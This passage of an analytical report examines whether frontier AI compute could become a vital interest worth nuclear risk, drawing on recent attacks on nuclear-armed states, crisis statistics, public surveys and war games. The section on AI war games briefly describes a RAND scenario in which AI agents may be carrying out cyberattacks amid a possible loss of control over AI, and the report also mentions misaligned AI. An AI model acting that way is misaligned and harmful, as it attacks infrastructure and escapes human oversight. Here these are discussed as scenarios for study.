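| Ukraine in Kursk, from August 2024 | More than 1,000 square km for several months | Looser nuclear policy, launch of a nuclear-capable missile | Conventional counter-offensive |
| Ukraine on Russian bomber bases, June 2025 | About ten bombers, with perhaps ten more damaged | Warnings from officials | Missile and drone attacks on Ukraine |
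| Ukraine on Russian refineries, since 2024 | Nearly half of refining at the worst point | Warnings from officials | Repairs, rationing, conventional strikes |
| India on Pakistan, May 2025 | About 50 people by Pakistan's count, damage to air bases | Reports that Pakistan's nuclear command would meet | Missile and drone attacks on Indian bases |
| Iran on Israel, 2024 to 2026 | About 30 people in June 2025, a refinery, laboratories | None in public | Air strikes on Iran |

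### Israel, the Falklands and Kargil

Israel came closest to a nuclear decision. Arnan Azaryahu, an aide to an Israeli minister, later told the historian Avner Cohen that on the second day of the 1973 war, Defence Minister Moshe Dayan proposed preparing a nuclear demonstration and Prime Minister Golda Meir refused. Egypt had planned only a short advance into the Sinai, which Israel had occupied since 1967, and its army never came near an Israeli city. Syrian tanks on the Golan Heights were a more immediate danger, but Israel drove them back within days. The war therefore fell well short of the kind of threat to national survival that Israeli planners had associated with nuclear use.

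The Falklands were British territory with about 1,800 inhabitants, 8,000 miles from London, when Argentina invaded them in 1982. Several British warships sailed with nuclear depth charges aboard, mainly because they left too quickly to unload them, but a defence minister told the House of Lords that there was no question of using nuclear weapons. Britain cared enough about the islands to fight for them and could win with conventional forces.

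The Kargil war came a year after India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons. Pakistani soldiers occupied mountain posts on the Indian side of the line that divides Kashmir. India could have crossed the line to cut their supply routes, but it ordered its forces to stay on their own side. Its infantry attacked uphill and suffered heavy casualties. Fear of nuclear escalation was probably one reason for the order, although India also wanted American support, which it got. India was determined to recover the posts, but it limited the nuclear risk it took to do so.

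### Kursk, the radars and the bombers

Ukrainian troops entered Russia's Kursk region on 6 August 2024, beginning the largest foreign seizure of Russian land since the Second World War. More than 120,000 people left their homes. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, and its conventional forces retook the land by the following April with the help of about 11,000 North Korean soldiers. Ukraine had held less than a ten-thousandth of Russia's territory, and because conventional forces could take it back, President Putin never had to choose between losing it for good and using nuclear weapons. President Volodymyr Zelensky's conclusion two weeks into the operation, that it had exposed Russia's red lines as an illusion, was therefore too broad.

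Putin did send nuclear signals during the fighting. In November 2024, while Ukraine still held part of Kursk, he approved the looser nuclear policy. Two days later, after Ukraine had fired American and British missiles into Russia, his forces fired the Oreshnik, a new nuclear-capable missile, without a nuclear warhead at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro.

Ukraine has also attacked parts of Russia's nuclear forces. In May 2024 its drones damaged a radar at Armavir, in southern Russia, that would warn Moscow of incoming missiles, and attacked another near Orsk with uncertain results. American officials privately told Ukraine they were worried. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine launched 117 drones from trucks parked near Russian air bases, some of them thousands of kilometres from the front. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that it hit about 20 and damaged about half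 of those beyond repair. Russia no longer builds the Tu-95 and Tu-22M3 bombers it lost. Keith Kellogg, President Trump's envoy for Ukraine, warned that attacking an opponent's nuclear forces raises the risk because nobody knows how the opponent will react.

These attacks are consistent with the theory that retaliatory forces are a vital interest, because Russia kept its missile submarines, land-based missiles and most of its radars, and could still have retaliated against anyone. Ukraine also had no nuclear weapons with which to exploit a gap in Russia's early-warning coverage. If the United States had destroyed the same radar and bombers, Russian leaders would have had to consider whether a nuclear first strike was coming. Russia's restraint shows that a nuclear-armed state can tolerate partial damage to its nuclear forces from a weaker enemy, but it provides little evidence of how such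 a state would react to an attempt to disarm it.

The policy's condition about massed drones crossing the border seems to have had little effect. On 16 March 2026 Russia reported shooting down at least 494 Ukrainian drones (OSW, *Ukraine launches massed drone attacks on Russia. Day 1483 of the war*, 2026), but it continued to fight a conventional war.

### The campaign against refineries

Refineries are typical economic assets because they are valuable, replaceable and easy to insure in peacetime. Ukraine has attacked Russia's refineries since 2024, when The Insider counted 24 attacks on 15 oil and gas plants. *Russian Oil Sector Battered but Not Broken by Ukrainian Air Attacks* (Vakulenko, 2026) found that Ukraine attacked refineries 26 times in April and May 2026, and that Russia's output of refined oil fell by up to 13%. In June, Ukrainian drones got through the air defences around Moscow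 and hit both processing units at the city's refinery.

The losses grew much larger in the autumn. Ukraine resumed regular attacks in late October, after an energy ceasefire announced by Trump collapsed, according to the Russian exile news site Meduza (2026). Three weeks later, industry sources cited by Reuters estimated that refining had fallen by 45% and that the attacks had disrupted or halted 15 of the 35 largest refineries (Meduza, *Ukrainian drone attacks have cut the amount of oil Russia refines*, 2026). By 1 December refining was at its lowest level since the late 1990s and Russia was buying fuel abroad (RBC-Ukraine, *Ukraine's strikes on refineries revert Russian oil refining to past levels*).

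Russia has mostly responded as a country would to any shortage. Vakulenko describes a race between drones and repair teams, limits on petrol purchases, and a rule that lets companies sell lower-grade petrol as higher-grade. Russia also exported crude oil that it could not refine. In the second half of April, its seaborne exports were about 500,000 barrels a day above their average for the previous three years. These measures reduced Russia's losses from the attacks, so V in the critical-risk formula was smaller than the damage to the refineries would suggest. Negotiation also helped. Ukraine paused its attacks for three months in 2025 under a US-brokered moratorium.

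On 23 November 2026 Dmitry Medvedev, the former president who is now deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, explained in a law journal article why Russia had not used nuclear weapons. He argued that Ukraine and its supporters had "formally" created situations in which Russia considers a nuclear strike, but that the president always weighs whether a response would be proportionate to "the actual damage inflicted". Open Magazine's *Dmitry Medvedev Says Ukraine, NATO Actions Have Prompted Russia to Consider Nuclear* (2026) quotes these remarks from Russian state media. According to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti (2026), he also wrote that Russia had so far had no direct need to use nuclear weapons in Ukraine.

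If Medvedev meant this, then meeting a condition in the published policy is not enough to bring a nuclear reply, and the decision also depends partly on the scale of the damage. But he has little formal power and often makes nuclear threats. According to vlasti.net (2026), the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, thinks the article was meant to frighten Western governments into stopping Ukraine's drone and missile attacks. If that is right, Russia was using nuclear threats to try to gain some protection for its refineries and factories, without accepting much nuclear risk to defend them.

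### India and Pakistan in May 2025

In May 2025 India and Pakistan, both nuclear-armed, attacked each other's home territory. On 22 April gunmen had killed 26 people, most of them tourists, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement, and on 7 May India attacked nine sites that it said belonged to militants. On the night of 9 May it began striking Pakistani air bases, including Nur Khan in Rawalpindi, which is close to the headquarters of the organisation that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons.

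Pakistan answered with missiles and drones against Indian bases. Its military announced that the prime minister had called a meeting of the National Command Authority, which controls the country's nuclear weapons, but the defence minister then denied that any meeting was planned. The two countries agreed to a ceasefire on 10 May, after American officials telephoned both sides.

None of the damage came near the thresholds that General Kidwai described in 2002. Pakistan lost no large area of land and only a small part of its forces. Still, both governments knowingly attacked a nuclear-armed opponent, so the episode is better evidence about vital interests than Russia's war with Ukraine. India wanted to punish the killing of its citizens and discourage further attacks, and Pakistan wanted to show that India could not bomb its territory without retaliation. Neither attacked to protect an economic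 asset, and territory and the message their attacks sent mattered far more than the runways and hangars. We do not know how much nuclear risk the two governments thought they were running, so we can't infer their critical risks from the episode.

### Iran's attacks on Israel

Iran fired more than 300 drones and missiles at Israel in April 2024 and about 180 ballistic missiles that October. Israel and its partners intercepted most of them, and Israel replied with limited air strikes. In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, military commanders and scientists, and Iran responded with more than 500 ballistic missiles over twelve days. One Iranian attack shut down the oil refinery at Haifa and killed three workers. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and Israel and Iran were again at war.

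Israel did not need nuclear weapons in any of these exchanges, because its aircraft could bomb Iran almost at will. Iran could hurt Israel but could not invade it. Israel might have acted differently if its air defences had failed or if Iran had used chemical weapons against Israeli cities.

On 15 June 2025 an Iranian missile hit the Weizmann Institute of Science in Rehovot, one of Israel's leading research centres. It wrecked a building used for biological and cancer research and damaged a new chemistry building. The institute estimated its losses at $300 million to $500 million and reported that about 45 laboratories had been destroyed. The buildings were empty at that hour, but some researchers lost samples that they had collected over many years and could not buy. Israel was already bombing Iran and continued its conventional strikes.

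The Weizmann attack shows that a scientific asset can be irreplaceable without being a vital interest in nuclear strategy. The lost samples might have led to new medicines, but their loss did not make Israel any easier to attack.

### Chip factories in Russia

Kremniy El, in Bryansk, is one of Russia's largest microelectronics makers. It employs about 1,700 people and sells nearly everything it makes to the Defence Ministry, including parts for air-defence systems and Kalibr cruise missiles (The Moscow Times, 2026). Ukrainian drones forced it to stop work in October 2024 (Artemchuk, 2024). The factory said six more drones stopped it again in January 2025 (The Moscow Times, 2025).

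Ukraine did more damage on 10 March 2026 with Storm Shadow cruise missiles supplied by Britain and France. The Ukrainian General Staff claimed that a fire of about 1,000 square metres had destroyed the roof of the main production building and that the factory would be out of action for about six months (RBC-Ukraine, *Strike on Bryansk plant could halt Iskander chip supply for six months*). OSW noted a week later that no published satellite images had confirmed this. Ukraine attacked the factory again on 7 July, according to the Ukrainian channel 24 Kanal (2026), so it presumably still considered the factory worth attacking.

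The Kremlin accused British specialists of taking part in the March attack and promised to take Britain's role "into account" (Reuters, *Kremlin says Britain was involved in Ukraine's missile strike on Russia*, 2026). Russia's Foreign Ministry accused Britain of being ready to take the conflict to "a fundamentally new level". *Russia blames UK for Storm Shadow strike on military plant* (Zadorozhnyy, 2026) presents this as a Russian threat, but the words it quotes are an accusation about British intentions. Two days later, Russia summoned the British and French ambassadors to protest (The Moscow Times, *Moscow Summons British and French Ambassadors Over Deadly Ukrainian Attack on Bryansk*, 2026). British officials told the Kyiv Independent that the accusations were unfounded.

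These protests are more revealing than Russia's failure to use a nuclear weapon against Ukraine. Russia believed, or at least claimed, that two nuclear-armed states had helped destroy a military chip factory on its soil. It could have retaliated against a British or French target and accepted the resulting nuclear risk, but it chose to protest diplomatically.

Russian officials also complained mainly about the people who had died and the foreign missiles that had killed them. Iulia Zhdanova, who leads the Russian delegation at arms control talks in Vienna, called the strike a terrorist attack on the civilian population of Bryansk and said eight people had died (Zhdanova, 2026, *Special military operation to demilitarize and denazify Ukraine*). The regional governor did not say what the missiles had hit. Russia may have kept quiet about the factory to hide a military loss, so its silence does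 not prove that the chips were unimportant. But a government that wanted others to treat its chip factories as off limits would have had to say so, and this strike was an obvious occasion to do it.

Ukraine has since attacked other chip factories. In June 2026 it badly damaged the main production building of a semiconductor plant in Voronezh that supplied parts for cruise missiles, according to the Taiwanese site TechNews (2026). On 23 October Storm Shadow missiles reportedly hit the Proton electronics plant in Oryol, according to open sources (Murdoch, *Russian plant supplying components for Iskander missiles reportedly struck*, 2026). Russia's military has responded by attacking the same kind of target. On 8 July, the day after the fourth attack on Kremniy El, the Defence Ministry announced strikes on arms factories in Kyiv, calling them a response to Ukrainian attacks in general (Sputnik,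 *Russia Launches Massive Retaliation Strikes on Ukraine's Defense Industry*, 2026).

### American property abroad

Two recent attacks on American technology companies abroad help to separate the value of an asset from that of home territory.

On 21 August 2025, two Russian cruise missiles hit an electronics factory owned by the American company Flex in Mukachevo, western Ukraine. They wounded at least 19 people and caused a large fire, according to Bloomberg's *Russian Missiles Strike US Electronics Plant in West Ukraine* (2025). Zelensky said the factory made everyday goods such as coffee machines. Trump said he was not happy about the attack, but the United States did not retaliate.

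In the other attack, on 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone landed near a third in Bahrain. The United States and Israel had attacked Iran the day before. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* describes this as the first confirmed military attack on one of the very large cloud companies. The strikes disabled two of the three groups of data centres in Amazon's Emirati region. Kahn (2026) reported in *Fortune* that banking and payment services failed, and Amazon warned that recovery would be "prolonged" (Tuoi Tre News, *Amazon cloud unit's data centers in UAE, Bahrain damaged in drone strikes*, 2026).

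Iran confirmed that it had chosen Amazon's facilities deliberately, and its Revolutionary Guards said they attacked the Bahrain site because it served the American military. The American armed forces run some AI models on Amazon's cloud but did not disclose whether the strikes affected this work. The United States was already bombing Iran, so its reply to the data centre attacks is impossible to separate from the rest of the war. The two host governments, which have no nuclear weapons, relied on air defences and diplomatic protests. There is no public record of an American official threatening nuclear retaliation for the damage.

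This is the only known military attack on large data centres belonging to a company from a nuclear-armed state, but its significance is limited. The buildings ran ordinary cloud services, and customers could move much of their work to other regions. US officials had no reason to think that losing the buildings would change the balance of power.

### The attacks that never happened

This record contains only attacks that nuclear weapons failed to prevent. An attacker who expects a nuclear reply will usually choose another target, so the attacks most likely to draw one are missing. Suppose an enemy could hit either a refinery or a missile submarine base, and only an attack on the base would carry a serious risk of nuclear war. A sensible enemy would hit the refinery. An observer who counted the attacks would find no nuclear replies and might wrongly conclude that the base was safe to attack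 too.

*Keeping a U.S.-China Conflict over Taiwan Under the Nuclear Threshold* (Geist, Beauchamp-Mustafaga and colleagues, 2024) describes a related bias. No crisis between nuclear-armed states has ended in nuclear war, so a study of only those crises will make leaders seem better at controlling escalation than they are. The paper also includes conventional cases in which leaders failed to control escalation, such as the German bombing of London in 1940.

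The number of cases is also too small to rule out a substantial risk. If ten attacks each carried an independent 5% chance of a nuclear reply, there would still be about a 60% chance that none of them drew one. Ukraine has attacked Russia far more than ten times, but those attacks are not independent, so after twenty refinery fires without a nuclear reply, a twenty-first added little evidence.

Some evidence suggests that the risk was real at certain moments. The journalist Bob Woodward reported in *War* (2024) that in the autumn of 2022 American intelligence officials saw a 50% chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons if Ukraine trapped the large Russian force near Kherson. Russia withdrew those troops safely that November, so the loss that most worried American officials, the destruction of an army, did not happen and is not in the table.

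Ukraine's supporters were also cautious. They refused to enforce a no-fly zone over Ukraine, and for two years they mostly forbade it to fire their long-range missiles into Russia. Geist and colleagues wrote in October 2023 that this ban was among the clearest limits of the war. Western governments relaxed it in stages during 2024, watching for a Russian reaction each time. When Ukraine hit a chip factory in Bryansk with a British missile in March 2026, Russia only protested. It might have reacted more strongly to the same attack in March 2022, before it had become used to so many smaller ones.

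Two other features of these cases limit what we can infer from them. None of the attacks threatened to destroy the victim as a state, except possibly in the first days of the 1973 war. Most of the attackers were also weaker than their victims, so the victims could expect to win, or at least survive, by conventional means.

### How a strike on frontier compute would compare

A strike on an American data centre would resemble the attacks on Kremniy El and the refineries in several respects. The target would belong to a company, which could eventually replace the equipment. The attack might kill only a few people, and no invasion would follow. If only these similarities mattered, the record suggests that the United States would reply with conventional weapons, sanctions or sabotage.

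But the attacker would probably be China or Russia, which could follow the first strike with something much worse, so American officials would take the attack more seriously than Russia took Ukrainian drones. The attacker's ability to retaliate would also discourage a nuclear reply. Russia and Israel refrained from using nuclear weapons even against enemies that had none, and an American president facing China would have much more to lose from a nuclear war than Israel had in its exchanges with Iran.

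Timing would also matter, because most of the recent attacks came during wars, when the victim already knew what its enemy wanted. If a missile hit Indiana in peacetime, Washington would have to guess the attacker's aims, and the strike would be hard to pass off as a mistake. When American aircraft accidentally bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999, Chinese leaders refused to believe the explanation, partly because they thought American weapons and intelligence were too good for such an error, as Geist and colleagues recount. Sabotage would leave more room for restraint. In October 1950, American pilots lost their way and bombed a Soviet military airfield, and Moscow protested only in private. A government that wanted to avoid a war could treat an unexplained fire at a data centre the same way.

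The most important difference is that some people believe frontier compute will decide which country dominates the next century. Nobody thought that about Russia's refineries, which pay for its war, or Kremniy El's chips, which guide its missiles. Governments have attacked facilities that they expected to transform a rival's power, but only when the rival had no nuclear weapons. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in 2025. The Soviet Union did not attack China's nuclear sites in 1969, when China already had nuclear weapons.

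## Statistics, surveys and war games: whether material stakes move decisions

Attacks on nuclear-armed states are too few and too different from one another to show how much an economic asset adds to a government's willingness to run nuclear risk. Researchers have looked for more evidence by comparing dozens of past crises, surveying the public about imaginary wars, and simulating crises in war games. These methods produce more observations, but the researchers also decide how to measure the stakes or what to tell participants about them, and that choice can produce the result.

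### Trade ties in past crises

In 1963 the political scientist Bruce Russett compared 17 cases in which a major power had threatened a smaller country that another state had some commitment to protect. Deterrence failed in 11 of them. Where it succeeded, economic ties between the defender and the smaller country seemed to matter more than the balance of military forces.

In *What Makes Deterrence Work?* (1984), Huth and Russett extended the test to 54 cases between 1900 and 1980. They measured economic ties by the protected state's share of the defender's foreign trade. Deterrence succeeded more often when economic and political ties were close and when the defender had the stronger forces locally. Neither a formal alliance nor nuclear weapons made a consistent difference.

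This is some of the best statistical evidence that material stakes affect deterrence, but we can learn little from it about nuclear risk. Many of the crises came before 1945, and in later ones the attacker often had no nuclear weapons. Close trade may have made a country worth a conventional war without making it a vital interest in the sense used here. Countries also trade heavily with neighbours and friends, so a government that protected a trading partner may have cared mainly about the partner's location or politics.

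Paul Huth then enlarged the set to 58 crises since 1885, and deterrence succeeded in 34 of them. In *Extended Deterrence and the Prevention of War* (1988), he put most weight on whether the defender could deny the attacker a quick victory, and on how it bargained during the crisis and in earlier disputes with the same opponent. Trade was not among the conditions he emphasised. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein disputed the cases and, according to Fearon (2002), accepted only 10 of them. A crisis counts as a success for deterrence only if the attacker meant to attack, and historians often can't tell whether it did.

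Like the record of attacks on nuclear-armed states, the crisis data include few countries that a protector obviously values, because attackers usually avoid them. Fearon examined this problem with the same 58 cases in *Signaling versus the Balance of Power and Interests* (1994). As a hypothetical example, suppose 100 small countries have close ties to a protector and 100 have weak ties. Only very determined attackers threaten the first group, so there are just five crises, and deterrence fails in three. Attackers threaten 40 countries in the second group, and deterrence fails in 16 cases. Close ties have saved many countries from attack, but a researcher who looks only at crises will find that deterrence fails more often with close ties (60%) than with weak ones (40%).

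Signorino and Tarar (2006), in *A Unified Theory and Test of Extended Immediate Deterrence*, tried to deal with part of this by building their statistical model from the choices the two sides face. In the model, the attacker decides whether to go ahead partly by guessing what the defender will do. They found that trade, arms transfers, alliances and nuclear weapons all influenced decisions, which contradicted much of the earlier work. Because a few dozen crises can support quite different answers depending on the model, we put little weight on any single estimate of the effect of trade.

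### Who prevails in a nuclear crisis

Vesna Danilovic measured stakes more broadly. In *When the Stakes Are High* (2002), she studied crises between major powers from 1895 to 1985 and rated each power's interest in the region where the crisis took place by its political, military and economic ties there. She concluded that these regional interests did more to make a threat credible than a power's efforts to commit itself. Her conclusion fits the American record in Europe and the Persian Gulf fairly well. But a regional measure cannot separate the importance of Gulf oil from that of Gulf bases, or the importance of Taiwan's chip factories from that of its position in the Pacific.

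Two other studies of whether nuclear weapons help a state get its way seem to have opposite results. In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013), Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann examined about 200 threats from 1918 to 2001 that demanded some change from the target. They found that nuclear-armed states succeeded about 20% of the time and other states about 32%. In *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013), Matthew Kroenig examined 20 crises between nuclear-armed states. He found that the side with more nuclear weapons achieved its main goals slightly more than half the time, and the side with fewer about 15% of the time.

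The studies disagree partly because they asked different questions. Sechser and Fuhrmann studied threats meant to gain something new, mostly against targets without nuclear weapons. Kroenig counted success at any crisis goal, including keeping what a state already had. He also recorded each crisis from both sides, so his 52 observations come from only 20 crises and are not independent, since one side usually lost if the other won. Nuclear-armed states may also make bolder demands than other states, which would lower their success rate even if the weapons helped.

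The coding of stakes matters more for our purposes than the argument about superiority.

| Study | Measure of stakes | What it would miss about frontier compute |
|---|---|---|
| Huth and Russett | The protected state's share of the defender's trade | The difference between a dollar of chips and a dollar of soybeans |
| Danilovic | A power's interests in a region | The value of one industry within the region |
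| Sechser and Fuhrmann | The type of demand, such as territory, leadership or policy | How dangerous the target thinks it would be to comply |
| Kroenig | Mainly how close the crisis is to home | Anything that matters for reasons other than distance |

Suppose an ally accounted for 2% of American trade but supplied nearly all the chips that American companies use to train AI models. Under the first measure, the ally would look like a minor interest. Now suppose China demanded the closure of a data centre in Indiana. Sechser and Fuhrmann's scheme would probably class this as a policy demand, like one about tariffs, whereas Kroenig's measure would give it high American stakes because Indiana is American soil. Neither rating would depend on what the AI models could do.

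The low success rate of nuclear threats still matters to a rival that wants such a site closed, because forcing a closure would be compellence, which nuclear weapons do not seem to have made easier. *Threading the Needle* (2025), an article on coercion in nuclear crises, argues that conventional force can succeed when the challenger has both an effective option that stays below certain escalation thresholds and strong nuclear forces to deter retaliation. Against a data centre, sabotage or a single missile might meet the first condition, so a rival might prefer a limited attack to a nuclear threat.

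### What the public would support

Surveys let researchers control the stakes exactly, though most have used soldiers' lives or terrorist attacks rather than economic losses. *Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino, 2013) asked Americans about a terrorist laboratory in Syria that was building a nuclear bomb. The United States could destroy it with conventional or nuclear weapons, and respondents read that either would kill about the same number of civilians. About 19% preferred the nuclear strike when both options had a 90% chance of success, and about half did when the conventional strike had only a 45% chance. *Atomic Aversion* concluded that the public has only a weak aversion to using nuclear weapons and thinks mainly about whether they would work.

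Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino took this further in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017). According to the Washington Monthly, they gave three nationally representative groups of Americans mock news stories about a war with Iran in which the United States faced a choice modelled on President Truman's in 1945. It could continue a ground invasion that would kill another 20,000 American soldiers, or drop a nuclear weapon on an Iranian city to force a surrender. About 56% preferred the bomb when it would kill 100,000 civilians, and about 48% when it would kill two million.

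Respondents in these surveys could choose a nuclear strike without risking one in return, because the Syrian terrorists had not finished their bomb and Iran had none. In the critical-risk formula, p was close to zero. The figures are often quoted as evidence that nuclear war is more thinkable than strategists assume, but they don't measure support for a strike that risks nuclear retaliation. In later experiments in the United States and India, described in Lawfare, between 37% and 54% of respondents supported nuclear use, even by a foreign country, against targets that also had no nuclear weapons.

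Gelpi and Assaf (2020) object more broadly that such surveys use fictitious scenarios stripped of real political stakes and context. CISAC's *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion*, a Stanford University overview of this research, reports that Americans' attitudes can also shift with the arguments they encounter in press reports. If a president told the public that a destroyed data centre had been the country's only protection against China, support for retaliation might therefore be much higher than any survey taken beforehand would suggest.

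In the survey closest to the case of an attack on computing hardware, Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider asked Americans how the United States should respond to an attack on a power plant (*Escalation firebreaks in the cyber, conventional, and nuclear domains*, 2019). Schneider's slides on the research, published by NSI (2018), show nine scenarios that vary both the weapon (cyber, conventional or nuclear) and the harm, such as economic damage or deaths. Respondents were less willing to escalate after a cyberattack than after a conventional or nuclear attack that did the same harm, which suggests they cared about more than the damage.

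This matters for the debate, described in slides from the Hoover Institution (2019), over whether governments respond to an attack's effects or to the means used. If an enemy wrecked the same computers with malware instead of a missile, the reasoning of Kreps and Schneider's respondents would call for a weaker response. Deaths may matter as well. *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation* (2022) reports an experiment in which Ryan Shandler and colleagues showed about 2,000 people in the United States, Britain and Israel news reports of attacks on infrastructure. Only lethal cyberattacks produced strong support for retaliation. Both results suggest that the public gives fairly little weight to economic damage alone. However, neither study presented the damaged asset as important to the balance of power, so people might respond differently to an attack on a data centre than to one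 on a power plant.

The Chicago Council on Global Affairs regularly asks Americans whether they would support sending troops if China invaded Taiwan, and 52% said yes in 2021. The question does not vary the importance of Taiwan's chip industry, so the answers cannot show how much the chips contribute to that support. We know of no published survey that asks people how much nuclear risk they would accept to protect Taiwan's chips, or how they would respond to an attack on an AI facility.

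### A technology that could disarm an opponent

In a war game, players have to agree on a decision and explain it. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, ran the same game with 580 players in 115 teams, at sites including the US Naval War College and Stanford, and in countries including Norway, Argentina and Thailand. About 71% of the players were American, and about 16% had nuclear expertise. Each team of four to six acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour over a border region. In the first scenario, the neighbour took over the region. In the second, it invaded the players' country and was considering a nuclear first strike.

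The teams differed only in what the designers told them about cyber weapons. Some were told they had access to the enemy's nuclear command system, and that an attack had "a high probability of success" and would cut off the enemy's ability to launch. Some were told the enemy had the same access to their system. Some were told both, and some neither. The designers deliberately made the weapon unrealistically powerful to see whether cyber operations would matter even in an extreme case.

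No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, 9% did, and all of them had the cyber weapon. The rate was 21% among teams that had it and were safe from the enemy's version, and 11% among teams that had it but were vulnerable to the enemy's. Only about ten teams account for these percentages, so the difference between the two groups could easily be chance. The pattern in conventional attacks is based on more cases. Of the 43 teams that planned to attack the enemy's nuclear forces, 39 included the cyber weapon in their plan.

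Teams that were only vulnerable never struck first. This is surprising, because in theory a state whose retaliatory forces are exposed has a reason to use them early. Many of these players said the vulnerability held them back because they doubted their own weapons would launch. Some tried to make themselves safer in more dangerous ways, by letting junior commanders fire without orders or by automating the launch.

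A government that feared a rival's future AI might attack a data centre while its own weapons still worked, to avoid ending up like the vulnerable teams. The game does not test that decision, because the players' weapons were already compromised. It is better evidence about the state that gets the technology first, which may become bolder than it should. More than 30% of the teams without the cyber weapon wrote one into their second plan, although the designers had given them no reason to think it existed.

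There was also a small economic stake, a port in the disputed region. The briefing booklets mentioned it, and many teams said they wanted to secure it, although nobody had drawn their attention to it. But they were already fighting over the territory around it, and the designers never removed the port to see whether decisions changed.

The game had no live opponent, and the second scenario did not depend on what a team had done in the first, so a team that ordered a nuclear strike never saw the reply. Schneider and colleagues still found a strong reluctance to use nuclear weapons. One player who argued for using them reported being "overruled and impeached" by the rest of the team.

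### Games about a race in AI

Games about AI usually begin with a strong assumption about what AI can do. In *Intelligence Rising*, teams race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. The American team stopped all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this had raised the chance of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. That link between chips and war may well be correct, but the session is not evidence for it, because the moderator asserted it and the Chinese team had not decided to invade.

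RAND ran its *Robot Insurgency* scenario four times with different participants, who played senior officials advising the US president. They first faced a massive cyberattack that the government was struggling to attribute, and later had to consider that AI agents themselves might be responsible. The game is a useful exercise in crisis management, but players do not have to decide whether American computing hardware is worth defending with nuclear threats. AI in this game is a source of attacks, so a player who wanted strong action would be responding to the harm and to a possible loss of control over AI.

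A Hoover Institution game involved more familiar stakes of alliance and territory, much like those in Berlin. According to *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, a journalist's account, a bipartisan group of staffers and China specialists in Washington played senior Chinese military officials. The script brought them to the brink of war over American naval patrols with Taiwan and reports that the president might declare an alliance and base troops on the island. Because the players were Americans guessing how Chinese generals think, the game may reveal more about American thinking than Chinese thinking.

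*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026), a RAND paper, uses a mathematical model instead of human players. It starts with a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China would grow fastest by cooperating, but each does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does. For example, if each gets 3 when both cooperate and 1 when both sabotage, and a lone saboteur gets 4 while its victim gets 0, then sabotage always earns a side one point more than cooperation. Both therefore sabotage, and each gets 1 instead of 3. Root then adds repeated play, pre-emptive strikes and "wonder weapons" from AGI breakthroughs, each of which makes the rivalry less stable.

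The result depends heavily on how dangerous sabotage is. Suppose, in the same invented example, that each side's sabotage added a 2% chance of a nuclear war, which both countries value at −100. A lone saboteur would now expect 4 − 2 = 2, less than the 3 it could get by cooperating. If its rival sabotaged, a country would expect −2 from cooperating and about −3 from sabotaging. Both countries would therefore cooperate. If AGI promised a weapon that could disarm the other side, the gain from sabotage might be large enough to make it the better choice again. Root also finds that dangers shared by both countries, such as misaligned AI or the spread of AGI to others, could create conditions for cooperation. A modeller can get either sabotage or restraint by choosing how much AI is worth and how dangerous an attack would be, and both quantities are in dispute.

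### How researchers could test the stakes directly

None of these surveys and games varies the economic value of the asset at stake while keeping the rest of the crisis the same. Designers could easily do this. They could tell one group that losing a data centre would cost $50 billion, a second that it would also put the country two years behind in AI, and a third that the rival could use those two years to find and destroy the country's missile submarines. They could also vary whether the data centre is in Indiana or abroad, and whether a missile or malware destroys it. Participants could then state their critical risk, while other groups could play the rival and decide whether to attack.

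If only the third group accepted much more risk, that result would support the view that technology becomes a vital interest by threatening retaliatory forces. If the second group did too, economic and political leadership would matter more than the Cold War record suggests. The answers would still be hypothetical, and it is hard for people to state their critical risk honestly when no lives are at stake.

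Researchers would also need many participants. *Signal*, an experimental game that the American defence website War on the Rocks discussed in 2026, collected enough human decisions for statistical analysis. Its designers also ran a survey on similar scenarios. Specialised nuclear weapons seemed to make escalation more likely in the survey, but the effect was weaker in the game. A survey about data centres might therefore overstate how strongly the same people would react after an hour of argument.

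AI players would be much cheaper than human ones, but Panda and Reddie argued in War on the Rocks in April 2026 that war games are valuable partly because they show how and why people reach their decisions. The instructions given to AI players could also determine the outcome. In a game with AI players that War on the Rocks described that September, nuclear weapons were used once one side had an explicit objective. If designers told an AI player to protect a data centre whatever the consequences, its willingness to risk nuclear war would mostly reflect that instruction.

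## Analyses of AI: what it would have to threaten to count as a matter of survival

No government has yet had to decide whether a rival's AI threatened its existence, so the evidence on this question consists of arguments about a future case. Most of the arguments rely on the same chain of beliefs. Before a rival's AI could look like a threat to survival, a leader would have to think that:

1. Advanced AI gives its holder a decisive strategic advantage.
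2. The lead comes quickly, and the other side cannot reverse it.
3. The lead defeats or bypasses second-strike forces.
4. The holder would use it to end its rival's independence or overthrow its regime.

The leader would also have to reach these conclusions early enough to act on them.

A leader need not be certain of any of this. Suppose a leader gives each of the four beliefs a 60% chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are true. The chance of subjugation is then 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 13%. If subjugation would be as bad as nuclear war, and an attack on the rival's AI would certainly prevent it, the leader could accept up to a 13% risk of nuclear war to carry out the attack. With 30% for each belief, the acceptable risk would be under 1%. Moderate differences over each belief can therefore lead people to opposite conclusions about whether AI is worth a nuclear crisis.

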